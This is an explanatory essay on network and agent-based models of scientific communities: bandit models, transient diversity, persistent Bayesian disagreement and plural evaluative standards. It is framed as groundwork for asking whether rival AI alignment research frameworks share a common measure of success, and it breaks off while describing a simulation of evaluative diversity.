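# Shared measures of success in network models of science, and whether rival AI alignment frameworks have one

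## What do network models of science assume about success?

Network models of science are mathematical and computer models of how a community of researchers comes to agree on a theory or method. Each researcher is a point on a graph, and a line between two points means those researchers see each other's results. A few simple rules determine what each researcher tries next and how she revises her beliefs. Economists devised such models in the 1990s to study, for example, how a new crop spreads among farmers. Philosophers of science began using them in the late 2000s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) surveys the literature that followed.

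The best-known lesson of the models is that disagreement can be useful, because a community that agrees too early may agree on the wrong thing and stop trying the alternative. This lesson assumes that researchers can score all their results on one shared scale and pool them to choose between options. We call this the commensurable outcomes assumption. It is easy to miss because it is plainly true in the modellers' own examples.

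The assumption is much less clearly true of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment research is divided into frameworks, which are research programmes with their own concepts, questions and standards for a good result. This report uses three theoretical frameworks as test cases (shard theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism) because it is an open question whether a result in one could ever count for or against another.

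### Gamblers on a network

In statistics, a bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates, where one learns about an option only when somebody tries it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a nickname for a slot machine. Suppose a gambler can play two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Playing the one that has done better so far earns her the most if it really is the better machine, but she can find out whether it is only by spending coins on the other.

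The economists Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, put many such gamblers on a network. Each chooses an action, sees the outcomes of her own and her neighbours' actions, and chooses again. The working version, *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), specifies a set of actions open to everyone, a set of possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome given the action and the true state of the world, a reward for each outcome, and a sequence of rounds. The agents may start with different beliefs and have different neighbours, but they all assign the same probability to each outcome given the action and the state, and Bala and Goyal stipulate that the agents have the same preferences.

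The agents are also rather simple. Each takes whatever action looks best for the current round, without considering what she might learn from a different one. She learns from her neighbours' outcomes but does not use their choices to infer anything about evidence she has not seen.

Bala and Goyal use this to prove that in a connected network, one where a chain of neighbours links any two agents, everyone ends up with the same long-run payoff. Suppose Ann keeps taking one action forever and sees her neighbour Bob keep taking another. Ann's payoff must be at least as high as Bob's, or she would have switched. The same holds between Bob and whomever he watches, and since the chain eventually leads back to Ann, all the payoffs must be equal. The argument works only if Ann can see Bob's payoff and know that his action would give her the same payoff.

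In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman treated the agents as scientists and the actions as methods or theories they might pursue. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), which re-runs his simulations over a wider range of settings, explains the set-up with doctors. They all know that drug X has a success rate of 0.5. Drug Y is new, and its rate is either 0.5 plus a small amount or 0.5 minus that amount. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that Y is the better drug. If her belief is above 0.5, she prescribes Y to a batch of patients, and if it is below 0.5, she prescribes X. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using the results from her own patients and those of the doctors she is in touch with. The run ends when everyone prescribes X, because nobody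 then produces evidence about Y, or when everyone is nearly certain that Y is better.

### Adding a neighbour's counts to one's own

In a 2010 version, Zollman let the agents consider every possible success rate instead of only two. An agent's belief about an option is a Beta distribution, a curve over all the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), who use the same rule in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, suggest reading α as the number of successes seen so far and β as the number of failures. The agent's estimate of the success rate is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β). She learns from n further trials with s successes by adding s to α and n − s to β.

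A researcher knows nothing about a new treatment for stomach ulcers. Her belief about its success rate is Beta(1,1), under which every rate is equally likely and the mean is 0.5. She treats ten patients and six recover, so her belief becomes Beta(7,5), with a mean of 7/12, or 0.583. If she estimates the old treatment's success rate at 0.55, she will keep using the new one. A neighbour then reports that four of his ten patients recovered on the new treatment. She adds his four successes and six failures to her counts, which gives Beta(11,11) and a mean of 0.5. That is below 0.55, so she returns to the old treatment. She will learn nothing more about the new one unless one of her neighbours keeps using it.

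Bayes' rule allows this addition only if the treatment's success rate, p, is the same for both sets of results. The probability of her results is then proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁴ and the probability of his to p⁴(1 − p)⁶. Because both expressions contain the same p, multiplying them adds the exponents and gives p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is the curve Beta(11,11).

Suppose instead that he counts a patient as recovered when the pain stops within a week, while she counts one as recovered when the ulcer has not come back after a year. His success rate is then a different number, q. The product is p⁶(1 − p)⁴q⁴(1 − q)⁶, and unless she has a view on how q relates to p, her estimate of p should stay at 0.583. She could still add his counts to hers and use the result to choose a treatment, but the result would not be the success rate under either definition of recovery. The model relies on the commensurable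 outcomes assumption when it adds the two sets of counts.

### The case of peptic ulcers

Zollman illustrates the 2010 model with the historical dispute over what causes ulcers. Doctors had two explanations, excess acid and a bacterium. Both dated from the 1870s, and each had some evidence for it. Several researchers had seen spiral organisms in stomachs before 1900, and from 1915 doctors could relieve patients' symptoms with antacids. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that the earlier sightings came from contamination. After this large and careful study, research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities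 eventually fined him.

Palmer was wrong because he had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. By the late 1970s gastroenterologists were reporting that ulcers returned once patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs, and in 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall failed to persuade the profession by other means, so he drank a solution of the bacterium, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. Other groups replicated the work, and Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

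The dispute could end because both camps could count how many patients' ulcers healed and how many came back. Acid theorists and bacterial theorists disagreed about what caused ulcers and what could be seen under a microscope, but they could both recognize these outcomes. A doctor who had never believed in the bacterium could therefore use the results of one who had.

The model fits this case only partly, though. In a bandit problem, a community goes wrong because it happens to get unrepresentative results, which more trials of the same kind would correct. Palmer went wrong because of his method, and a thousand more biopsies with the same stain would have given the same wrong answer. Doctors did have a common measure of success available, but it wasn't obvious from the start and they had to settle on it. Antacids look like a success if patients are scored on relief from symptoms, but a failure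 if they are scored on whether the ulcer returns.

### Transient diversity

In the models, a community typically loses a good option because everyone learns of the same discouraging results at once. Zollman's 2007 paper gives an example in which four researchers, A to D, put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D think it is probably better, so only they try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get a mildly discouraging result, of a kind that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. When all four researchers have heard both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again. If D had not heard about C's result, her probability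 would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

Transient diversity is a period in which a community tries several options before settling on one. Under the definition in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, the period must last long enough for the community to identify the best theory, and the community must then converge on it. In Zollman's 2010 simulations, communities did better when their members had few links, and well-connected communities did better when their members started out with strong beliefs. When he combined few links with strong beliefs, many communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

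The idea that fewer links between researchers might help them find the better option attracted the most attention. Bala and Goyal had already shown that a "royal family", a small group that everyone watches, can by bad luck lead even an infinitely large society to abandon the better option. Zollman compared finite networks and found that communities in a ring, where each researcher hears from only two neighbours, found the better option more often than those in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, but took much longer.

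Rosenstock and colleagues showed that this benefit appears only under narrow conditions. Zollman had set the two success rates at 0.5 and 0.501, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. With 100 researchers and the original rates, researchers in a ring found the better option in every run and those in a complete network found it in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, found that size matters in a similar way. Over 2,000 rounds, cutting links helped groups of up to eight, whereas groups of twelve or more did best with about 35 per cent of the possible links. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025),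 in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, later compared several influences on premature convergence, including community size and the strength of prior beliefs. They concluded that cutting links is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that accuracy often requires a lot of resources.

The case for transient diversity has held up better under these corrections. Rosenstock and colleagues count the need for it among the few robust findings because it holds in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to cooperative teams and argues that many of the methods known to improve a team's solutions work by increasing transient diversity. Zollman's recent handbook chapter, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that diversity helps with difficult problems in both models and laboratory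 experiments. It helps little with easy problems because individuals can solve those on their own.

That is a good deal of support, but it all comes from models and experiments that assume outcomes are commensurable. In the bandit models, all agents count the same outcomes as successes. In the experiments that Zollman cites, people on a network search for solutions with a high payoff, and the experimenter sets the payoffs. Varying the number of agents, the shape of the network or the learning rule does not test what happens when agents no longer share a scale for measuring success.

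The scale matters because diversity helps a community through exploration, which is trying an option in a way that lets the result change which option others choose. A second trial by D would have been exploration, because A, B and C could have used the result when choosing their own options. If the result had meant nothing to them, the community would have learned nothing from its diversity.

### Five conditions for pooling results

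The commensurable outcomes assumption combines several conditions that can fail separately. Dividing it according to the components of Bala and Goyal's model gives five conditions.

1. *Shared options.* Researchers choose from the same list, and what one of them tries is something that the others could try too. If the neighbour's "new treatment" is a different drug from hers, his four successes belong to another option and should go into another count.
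2. *Shared observations.* Researchers can agree on what happened. A recovery in his records is an event that she would also have recorded as a recovery. This condition failed for a while in the ulcer dispute, when one stain showed bacteria and another did not.
3. *Shared likelihoods.* A likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation; it fixes how strongly the observation counts for or against the hypothesis. Zollman says of his four researchers that "all agree on these probabilities", meaning the 0.4 and the 0.6. If A had thought the discouraging results just as probable on either hypothesis, she would have stayed at 0.33 while the others moved.
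4. *Shared values.* Researchers agree on how good each outcome is, because they apply the same evaluative standard, the criteria by which a researcher decides how good a theory, method or result is. Agreement on the facts does not guarantee it. Two doctors may both note that the pain stopped and the ulcer came back, and still differ over whether the treatment worked.
5. *Repeated and timely feedback.* Researchers can try an option more than once, and they get the results soon enough to use them in the next choice. A simulated community can run through 10,000 rounds in an afternoon. A real one that gets a single trial in ten years has little chance of telling a bad option from bad luck.

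Researchers can pool evidence usefully even if they start with different beliefs. In Zollman's model, starting beliefs ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, but this did no harm because the same evidence moved everyone's beliefs in the same direction. The models rely on such differences, since a community whose members all favoured the same option from the start would have no diversity to preserve.

### Kuhn's two kinds of incommensurability

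Doubts about a common measure of success predate these models. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that rival scientific traditions can be incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn used the word in more than one sense, and two of them are relevant to pooling.

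One sense concerns meanings. Ptolemy's followers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the Sun. A claim about "the planets" therefore meant something different to each side, and neither could simply adopt the other's findings. Such differences threaten shared options and shared observations, because the rivals may lack a neutral description of what they tried and what they saw. They also threaten shared likelihoods, because asking how probable an observation is on each of two theories requires a statement of the observation that makes sense in both.

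The other sense concerns standards. Some of Newton's critics expected a theory of motion to explain how one body can attract another across empty space, and Newton offered a law of attraction without a mechanism. Critics and admirers could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the theory was a success. This kind of disagreement threatens shared values. Kuhn added in a 1977 essay that even scientists who accept the same virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, may weigh them differently. None of this affects feedback, which fails because some results take a long time to arrive.

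Kuhn held that incommensurable theories can still be compared, just as we can see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side even though no unit measures both exactly. So the five conditions are probably best treated as matters of degree. Two camps may describe most of their observations in the same words and only a few differently, and they can then pool the results they agree on.

Kuhn is one source of the network models' central idea, even though his view of standards differs from theirs. He thought that a community does well when its members back different theories for a while, and that differing standards made this possible. If all scientists followed one algorithm for choosing theories, he argued, they would all make the same choice at the same time. Zollman's simulations show that agents who reason in the same way and want the same thing will still disagree if they have different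 starting beliefs and limited information. This result counts against Kuhn's explanation, but it also meant that the model could leave out differences in standards. If Zollman had kept them, he would have had to specify whose standards each payoff reflected.

### The modellers' defence

The modellers can reply that the bandit model is an idealisation and was never meant to describe all science. Zollman presents his medical example as a generalisation of "a learning situation that some scientists unquestionably face". The model best fits theories that guide action. Accepting such a theory means treating a patient or planting a field in a certain way, and the action then goes well or badly. Weatherall and O'Connor apply the model to Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who in 1847 made the student doctors at his Vienna clinic wash their hands. Success in this case is the mother's survival, which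 has a probability of about 0.97 with hand-washing and 0.9 without. Semmelweis's peers rejected the practice, but presumably they also counted survival as success.

Rosenstock and colleagues treat network models only as "how-potentially" stories, which draw attention to something that might happen in real communities. They argue that such a story is worth following up when the effect persists under changes to the model, or when there is reason to think that the community in question meets the model's conditions.

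This defence seems right for medicine and farming, but Zollman goes further. Of the assumptions in his model that might cause concern, he worries least about the assumption that agents learn by observing payoffs. Payoffs, he says, merely stand for experimental outcomes, and agents will behave identically whether they are looking for the true theory or the most effective one, "however effectiveness is defined". The model does work for any definition of effectiveness, but not for several at once. If one researcher wants a theory that predicts and another wants a theory that explains, each can run the model on her own payoffs, but neither can add the other's counts to her own. Modellers have since built versions in which agents attach different likelihoods to the same result, or hold theories to different standards, and agents in those versions can no longer simply add each other's counts to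 their own.

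## What happens when researchers read the same results differently?

Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 signals, 60 positive and 40 negative, and three researchers use them to choose between two hypotheses, A and B. All three start at even odds. Ann thinks a positive signal has probability 0.6 if B is true and 0.4 if A is true. Each positive signal multiplies her odds on B by 1.5, and each negative signal divides them by 1.5. The 40 negatives cancel 40 of the positives, leaving 20, so Ann ends at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, in favour of B. Bob has the two probabilities the other way round, so he ends at the same odds in favour of A. Carol thinks a positive signal has probability 0.5 on either hypothesis, so she stays at even odds.

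All three saw the same data and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they didn't share likelihoods, which is one of the five conditions for pooling results. More data of the same kind would widen the disagreement, since a second batch with the same split would take Ann and Bob to odds of about 11 million to 1 in opposite directions. Ann and Bob started with the same beliefs, and no amount of this evidence will bring them back to agreement, unlike the researchers in Zollman's model, who start with different beliefs and come to agree as evidence accumulates.

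Ann and Bob can still exchange raw data, because they agree on how many signals were positive, but exchanging conclusions is riskier. Suppose Bob runs the second batch and reports only that it favours A by 3,325 to 1. If Ann takes his word for it, his report cancels her evidence and she goes back to even odds. If she had seen his 60 positives instead, she would have gone to 11 million to 1 for B.

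People often take Carol's position, though Bob's reversal may look artificial. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of an economist who thinks peer effects are small. When an estimate shows that they exist, she is more likely than her colleagues to think the data or the method unreliable, so she gives the estimate less weight. Semmelweis's colleagues may have treated his figures on hand-washing the same way, accepting that more mothers had survived but doubting that clean hands were the reason.

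### The classical results on merging opinions

Two well-known results suggest that disagreement of this kind should not last. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, provided the signals are informative. Two such people who watch the same signals must therefore end up agreeing. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events are possible, their forecasts of future observations will merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent. After 600 flips of the same coin, their forecasts differ by about one percentage point.

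Savage's result assumes that people know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Blackwell and Dubins do not need that assumption, but their theorem is about forecasts, and people can agree on forecasts while disagreeing about the hypothesis. For example, Ann is sure of B and Bob is sure of A, but each expects 60 per cent positives under the hypothesis they hold. They would make the same forecast for every future signal, so no future signal could settle their dispute.

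Ann and Bob are certain of their readings. A little doubt would make them more moderate, but they could still disagree permanently. Suppose Ann gives her own reading a probability of 0.9 and Bob's reading 0.1. For her, a long-run rate of 60 per cent positives then has probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if A is true. Her odds on B rise to about 9 to 1 after the first 100 signals and never go higher. If Bob gives Ann's reading a probability of 0.3, his odds settle at 7 to 3 for A.

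### When a tiny doubt is enough

That example involves a good deal of doubt about the signals, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that substantial disagreement can remain even when there is almost no doubt.

Ann and Bob can illustrate their main example. Both now agree that positive signals favour B. Ann is nearly certain that the long-run rate of positives will be within a fraction of a point of 60 per cent if B is true and of 40 per cent if A is true. Bob is nearly certain of 61 and 39, with the same narrow margins. Each also allows a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative, in which case any given rate is equally likely under A and B. Suppose the rate settles at 60 per cent. Ann becomes practically certain of B. Bob sees a rate outside both of his narrow bands, so he concludes that the signals were uninformative and returns to his initial belief. If the rate had settled at 61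 per cent, Bob would have become practically certain of B and Ann would have returned to her initial belief.

Both of them can foresee this. Each is nearly sure of discovering the truth and nearly sure that the other will not. If they start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for B, they will end at least about 1/3 apart, whatever the rate is.

The general theorem covers every model in which agents are certain of the signal probabilities and those probabilities differ between hypotheses. In any such model, adding a suitable form of uncertainty about the probabilities, however small, can make both agents almost certain that they will disagree substantially and permanently. This holds even when they agree on which probabilities are most likely.

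The words "of a suitable form" matter because other forms of doubt are harmless. Suppose Ann expects 60 per cent positives under B, Bob expects 70 under B and 30 under A, and the rate settles at 60. Bob's forecast is off by 10 points under B and by 30 under A. Whether this convinces him of B depends on how fast the probability he gives a result falls with its distance from his forecast. If it falls exponentially, or as a normal distribution does, then the smaller his uncertainty, the more probable a 10-point miss is relative to a 30-point one, and as his uncertainty approaches zero he comes to agree with Ann. If it falls only as the inverse square of the distance, a miss three times as large is nine times less probable, however small his uncertainty. Starting from even odds, Bob then stops at 9 to 1 for B, while Ann is practically certain of it.

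Statisticians call the slow decline a fat tail. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure of their own model. For instance, someone who trusts a normal distribution but does not know its variance ends up with a t-distribution, which has fat tails. Researchers in a young field seem to be similarly unsure, because they don't yet know how wrong their methods can be. But the result is a theorem about what can happen, and nobody has measured the tails of scientists' beliefs.

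Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more positive signals can reasonably make someone less confident of B. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

A community that seems to be converging may still split later. In one calculation, two agents start at 1/3 and 2/3 and know the signal probabilities to about three decimal places. Their expected disagreement shrinks over roughly the first 30 observations, then grows quickly and eventually approaches 5/9, more than they started with.

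Shared likelihoods would not guarantee agreement either. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) shows that ideally rational agents may polarize even with endless shared evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example with two policy questions, one on the economy and one on immigration. One person gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each question, and another gives it 3/8. Both then learn only that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person moves up to 3/4 on both questions and the second moves down to 1/4, although they agree completely on what the evidence means. The evidence ruled out mixed answers but could not distinguish between the two possibilities that remained. Shared likelihoods help a community only if its evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses.

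### When bigger experiments do harm

Unlike real scientists, Ann and Bob have so far never discussed how to read a signal. *Scientific disagreements and the diagnosticity of evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulation in which the simulated scientists can.

In the simulation, a community investigates one hypothesis, H, which is true. Each round, an experiment produces a series of ones and zeros, and every agent sees all the data. A one has probability 0.5 if H is true and, in the main runs, 0.6 if H is false. All the agents know the probability if H is false, but each has her own opinion about the probability if H is true. The simulation draws these opinions at random from a range around 0.5. After updating on the data, an agent talks to those whose belief in H and reading of the evidence are both close enough to hers. She adopts the average of their readings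 and her own, then re-evaluates all the past evidence.

An agent who is wrong enough about what H predicts will treat evidence produced by H as evidence against it. With these numbers, any agent who thinks the probability of a one under H is below 0.4 or above 0.6 will do this. If the agents' estimates of that probability range from 0.2 to 0.8, about two thirds of the community starts out making this mistake.

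Even so, an average of 78 per cent of runs across all settings ended in correct consensus, and nearly all the others ended with the community divided. The spread of initial readings had the largest effect on the outcome. Communities did better when their members were willing to talk to people who differed more from them.

In the bandit models, Rosenstock and colleagues found that larger samples only help. In this simulation, surprisingly, larger samples made correct consensus less common when agents were moderately tolerant of other readings of the results.

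Michelini and colleagues explain this with three researchers called Wilma, Luke and Heidi, and their story can be illustrated with numbers. Wilma correctly estimates that a one has probability 0.5 under H, while Luke estimates 0.3 and Heidi 0.7. Each will talk to anyone whose estimate and belief in H are both within 0.3 of their own. Suppose the first experiment has ten data points, five of them ones. Wilma's belief in H rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the others' beliefs fall to 0.34. Luke's and Heidi's estimates are too far apart for them to talk to each other, but both can still talk to Wilma. Luke's estimate then moves to 0.4 and Heidi's to 0.6, and after one more conversation all three estimates are 0.5.

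Now suppose the first experiment has 100 data points, 50 of them ones. Wilma's belief in H goes to 0.89 and the others' to about 0.001. Nobody is close enough to talk to anyone else, so Luke and Heidi keep their faulty readings and reject H for good.

Michelini and colleagues do not recommend smaller studies, which have other disadvantages and in some settings made a wrong consensus more likely. They suggest that a field whose members read evidence differently should make time to discuss how to read it, for instance at dedicated conferences. Their model favours discussion, though, because it assumes that the initial readings are centred on the correct value, so averaging them tends to bring people closer to the truth. In a field where most people share the same mistaken assumption, averaging would spread the mistake. They suggest that later models relax the assumption that readings are centred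 on the correct value.

### Sharing predictions and sharing verdicts

Michelini's agents all see the same data, but specialists usually don't and must rely on what other specialists tell them. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) ask what specialists should tell each other.

Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. On the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases phlogiston into the air and so should lose mass, while on the oxygen theory it takes up oxygen and gains mass. Each simulated agent holds both theories at once. It has beliefs about what each theory predicts for three measurable quantities (the extent of combustion, the uptake of gas and the change in mass) and separate beliefs about how much support each theory deserves relative to its rival.

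In the experiment that matters most here, the burning substance takes up gas and gains mass. Eight agents observe only the gas and eight observe only the mass. Both theories predict the same average gas uptake, so the gas observers' own evidence gives them little reason to prefer either. The mass observers' evidence clearly favours oxygen.

When the two groups shared only their predictions under each theory, the mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers phlogiston. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups came to favour oxygen. This is probably because each agent adjusts her version of a theory to fit what she sees. After a few observations of mass gain, a mass observer's version of the phlogiston theory no longer predicts such a large loss. Her colleagues receive only the adjusted prediction, so they can learn how badly the original one failed only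 from how much support she gives the theory.

A second experiment had a similar result. Twenty-four agents first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the evidence changed to favour oxygen. After the change, four agents still observed everything, while the other twenty had only weak evidence about gas and mass. The twenty moved almost entirely to oxygen when agents shared their support for the theories, but did not do so within the 600 rounds when agents kept it private. When agents shared only their predictions, the twenty predicted slightly better but changed theory even more slowly than they did with no communication.

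An agent who adopts her colleagues' verdicts trusts them to have read their evidence well. That worked here because the mass observers had strong evidence and read it correctly. But in the 100-signal example, Ann trusted Bob's verdict and lost everything she had learned.

Hallgren and colleagues state a further limit, the most important one for alignment research, which is that their agents already agree on which theories are the candidates and what the terms in them mean. When a gas observer hears that a mass observer supports "oxygen", both have the same theory in mind, and both mean the same quantity by "mass change". The paper does not model communication between groups with incompatible vocabularies. The historical chemists could not rely on such agreement. Joseph Priestley, for example, called the gas that Lavoisier named oxygen "dephlogisticated air". If two groups cannot match up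 their theories, neither can use the other's reports of support for a theory.

### Outcomes without methods

In Bala and Goyal's model, agents see both what their neighbours did and how it turned out. In Danenberg and Wolitzky's *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (2026), agents see only how it turned out. For example, a farmer may see her neighbour's harvest without knowing how he planted, and a drug company may see how well a competitor's drug works without knowing the research strategy behind it.

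In their model, agents act one after another. Each has some private information and sees all the earlier outcomes but none of the earlier actions. They share the goal of choosing the action that fits the true state of the world, and they all know how likely each outcome is for each action in each state.

Suppose only one of two planting techniques suits the local soil. The right technique succeeds three times in four and the wrong one once in four. Public opinion is evenly split, so farmers act on their private information, which leads them to the right technique 65 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 57.5 per cent, whichever technique suits the soil. Observers who see only harvests therefore learn nothing about which technique is right, so public opinion stays evenly split and the next farmers are in the same position.

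Better private information makes this trap harder to escape. Farmers who know little mostly follow public opinion, so an observer can guess which technique they used and learn from the harvest, whereas the choices of farmers who know a lot are hard to predict. In this example, the community escapes from almost any starting point as long as private beliefs stay between about 0.3 and 0.7, but it can get stuck once they range more widely. At that threshold, the long-run share of correct choices in the worst case drops from 100 per cent to about 60 per cent.

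The result depends on details of the model. Danenberg and Wolitzky note that learning almost always succeeds when there are more than two possible outcomes. In an earlier model by Wolitzky, where a large population acts at the same time, good private information helps learning instead of hindering it. When farmers can also see which technique their neighbours used, every harvest becomes informative again, which is a good argument for publishing methods along with results.

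Results can also change as people pass them on. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study chains of people who relay a claim and sometimes get it wrong. Suppose that at each step a negative message has a 10 per cent chance of turning positive, and a positive one has a 5 per cent chance of turning negative. After twenty steps, 68 per cent of messages are positive if the claim is true and 64 per cent if it is false. A listener who knows both error rates can learn the truth from enough independent sources. But if the second rate were 6 per cent, a true claim would also produce about 64 per cent positives. A listener unsure of the rates therefore cannot tell these two cases apart, even with infinitely many sources.

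### What the agents still share

The four main models each take away something that the bandit models assumed, but they leave a good deal in place.

| Model | What differs or is missing | What agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Certainty about how often each hypothesis produces each signal | The hypotheses, every signal, and eventually their forecasts of future signals |
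| Michelini and colleagues | The probability of the data if the hypothesis is true | The hypothesis, all the data, and the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false |
| Hallgren and colleagues | Which quantity each group observes | The candidate theories, the meanings of their terms, and the rule for crediting a theory |
| Danenberg and Wolitzky | Knowledge of what others did | The options, the outcomes, their probabilities, and the definition of success |

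These disagreements can be resolved because of what the people involved share. Wilma, Luke and Heidi can discuss how to read a data point because they agree on which data points they have. The gas observers can use the mass observers' verdicts because both groups are referring to the same two theories. The farmers could tell each other how they planted. Ann and Bob's disagreement is the hardest to resolve because more signals will not help. They would need separate evidence about how the signals arise, much as doctors in the ulcer dispute needed a better stain.

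The agents in all four models also agree on what counts as being right. Hallgren's agents disagree about combustion, but they all judge a theory by how probable it made an observation beforehand. A chemist who valued explanation over prediction would judge theories differently, and learning which theory predicted better might not change her mind.

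## What happens when researchers judge theories by different standards?

Suppose a group of agricultural scientists wants to reduce hunger in a poor country. They can develop genetically modified crops, or they can study the local land and improve how people farm it. They all agree that the crops are more likely to work. Some still choose to study the land because they fear that the new crops would damage it. Others choose the crops because hungry people cannot wait for a slower solution.

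Politi (2021), in *Formal models of the scientific community and the value-ladenness of science*, uses this example to show what models of scientific communities leave out. The scientists agree about the evidence and broadly want the same thing, but they disagree about how bad the possible side effects would be. They therefore lack shared values, one of the five conditions for pooling results.

The models that Politi criticises include Zollman's and an older one by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In 1990 Kitcher imagined scientists who compete for credit. They all know which method is most likely to succeed, but a few work on a less promising one because it has fewer competitors, so their self-interest produces a useful division of labour. Politi's scientists may divide themselves differently. If most of them fear for the land, most will choose the method that is less likely to succeed, and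 nobody can judge whether that division is good without deciding which risk is worse.

In *The division of cognitive labor*, Bedessem (2018) objects to the structure of the models. A modeller starts with one objective shared by the whole community, lists the available means, and scores each by how well it serves that objective. This makes sense for finding the structure of a particular molecule, but less sense for explaining human behaviour, an example Bedessem takes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Geneticists, neuroscientists and researchers who study the social environment may each discover some of the causes of a behaviour. If so, each approach supplies part of the explanation, and it is a mistake to ask which is the most efficient way to get the whole explanation.

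### The case for several standards

A modeller could reply that scientists with different standards should first find out which one is right. Pluralists such as Longino and Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, argue that several standards can be legitimate at once.

Researchers sometimes judge theories by different standards because they have different aims. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, give the example of climate modelling, where a researcher who wants to predict global averages and one who wants to simulate a region's climate can reasonably prefer different models. They also describe two early models of photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig proposed one in 1843 to help increase crop yields, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists valued both models until the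 1920s, and no fact about plants could have settled which aim was more important.

Scientists can also disagree because they weigh the harm of a mistake differently. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose two toxicologists agree that a pesticide has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless. One refuses to call it harmless for fear of poisoning farm workers, while the other accepts that it is for fear of losing harvests. Politi reports a common reply that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the 95 per cent and leave the decision to governments.

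This reply works well for pooling results. If both toxicologists publish probabilities instead of verdicts, each can use the other's work. It helps the climate modellers less, because they disagree about what a model should predict. They could publish how well each model does on both tasks for everyone to use, but they would still have no agreed way to combine those figures into a single score.

Chang adds that researchers with different standards can benefit from one another. Lavoisier, for instance, used the experimental results of phlogiston theorists to develop his own theory. Chang concludes that society should support several lines of research instead of concentrating its resources on one. Pluralists can still reject some standards, such as favouring a theory because a company pays the researcher to do so. Michelini and Osorio assume that somebody has already excluded such standards.

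### Giving each researcher her own scores

Michelini and Osorio built a simulation to find out when such a community does well. They believe it is the first formal model of how plural values and aims affect science. It represents an approach, which can be a theory, a method or a research programme, as a string of ones and zeros. Each position stands for a choice between two components, such as whether a climate model includes ice sheets. The number of positions, N, is 10 in the baseline, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible approaches.

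A researcher scores each of an approach's ten components between 0 and 1, and her score for the whole approach is the average. A component's score also depends on K other components. Ice sheets might improve a climate model only if the model also has a detailed ocean. In the baseline K is 5, so each score depends on six components, including the one being scored, which can be combined in 64 ways. A researcher's full set of standards for the ten components consists of 640 scores.

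Each of the 640 scores is independently controversial with probability d, the diversity coefficient. For a controversial score, the simulation draws between two and five different values and gives each researcher one of them at random, which splits the community into camps. For any other score, all researchers get the same random value. At d = 0, everyone has the same standards.

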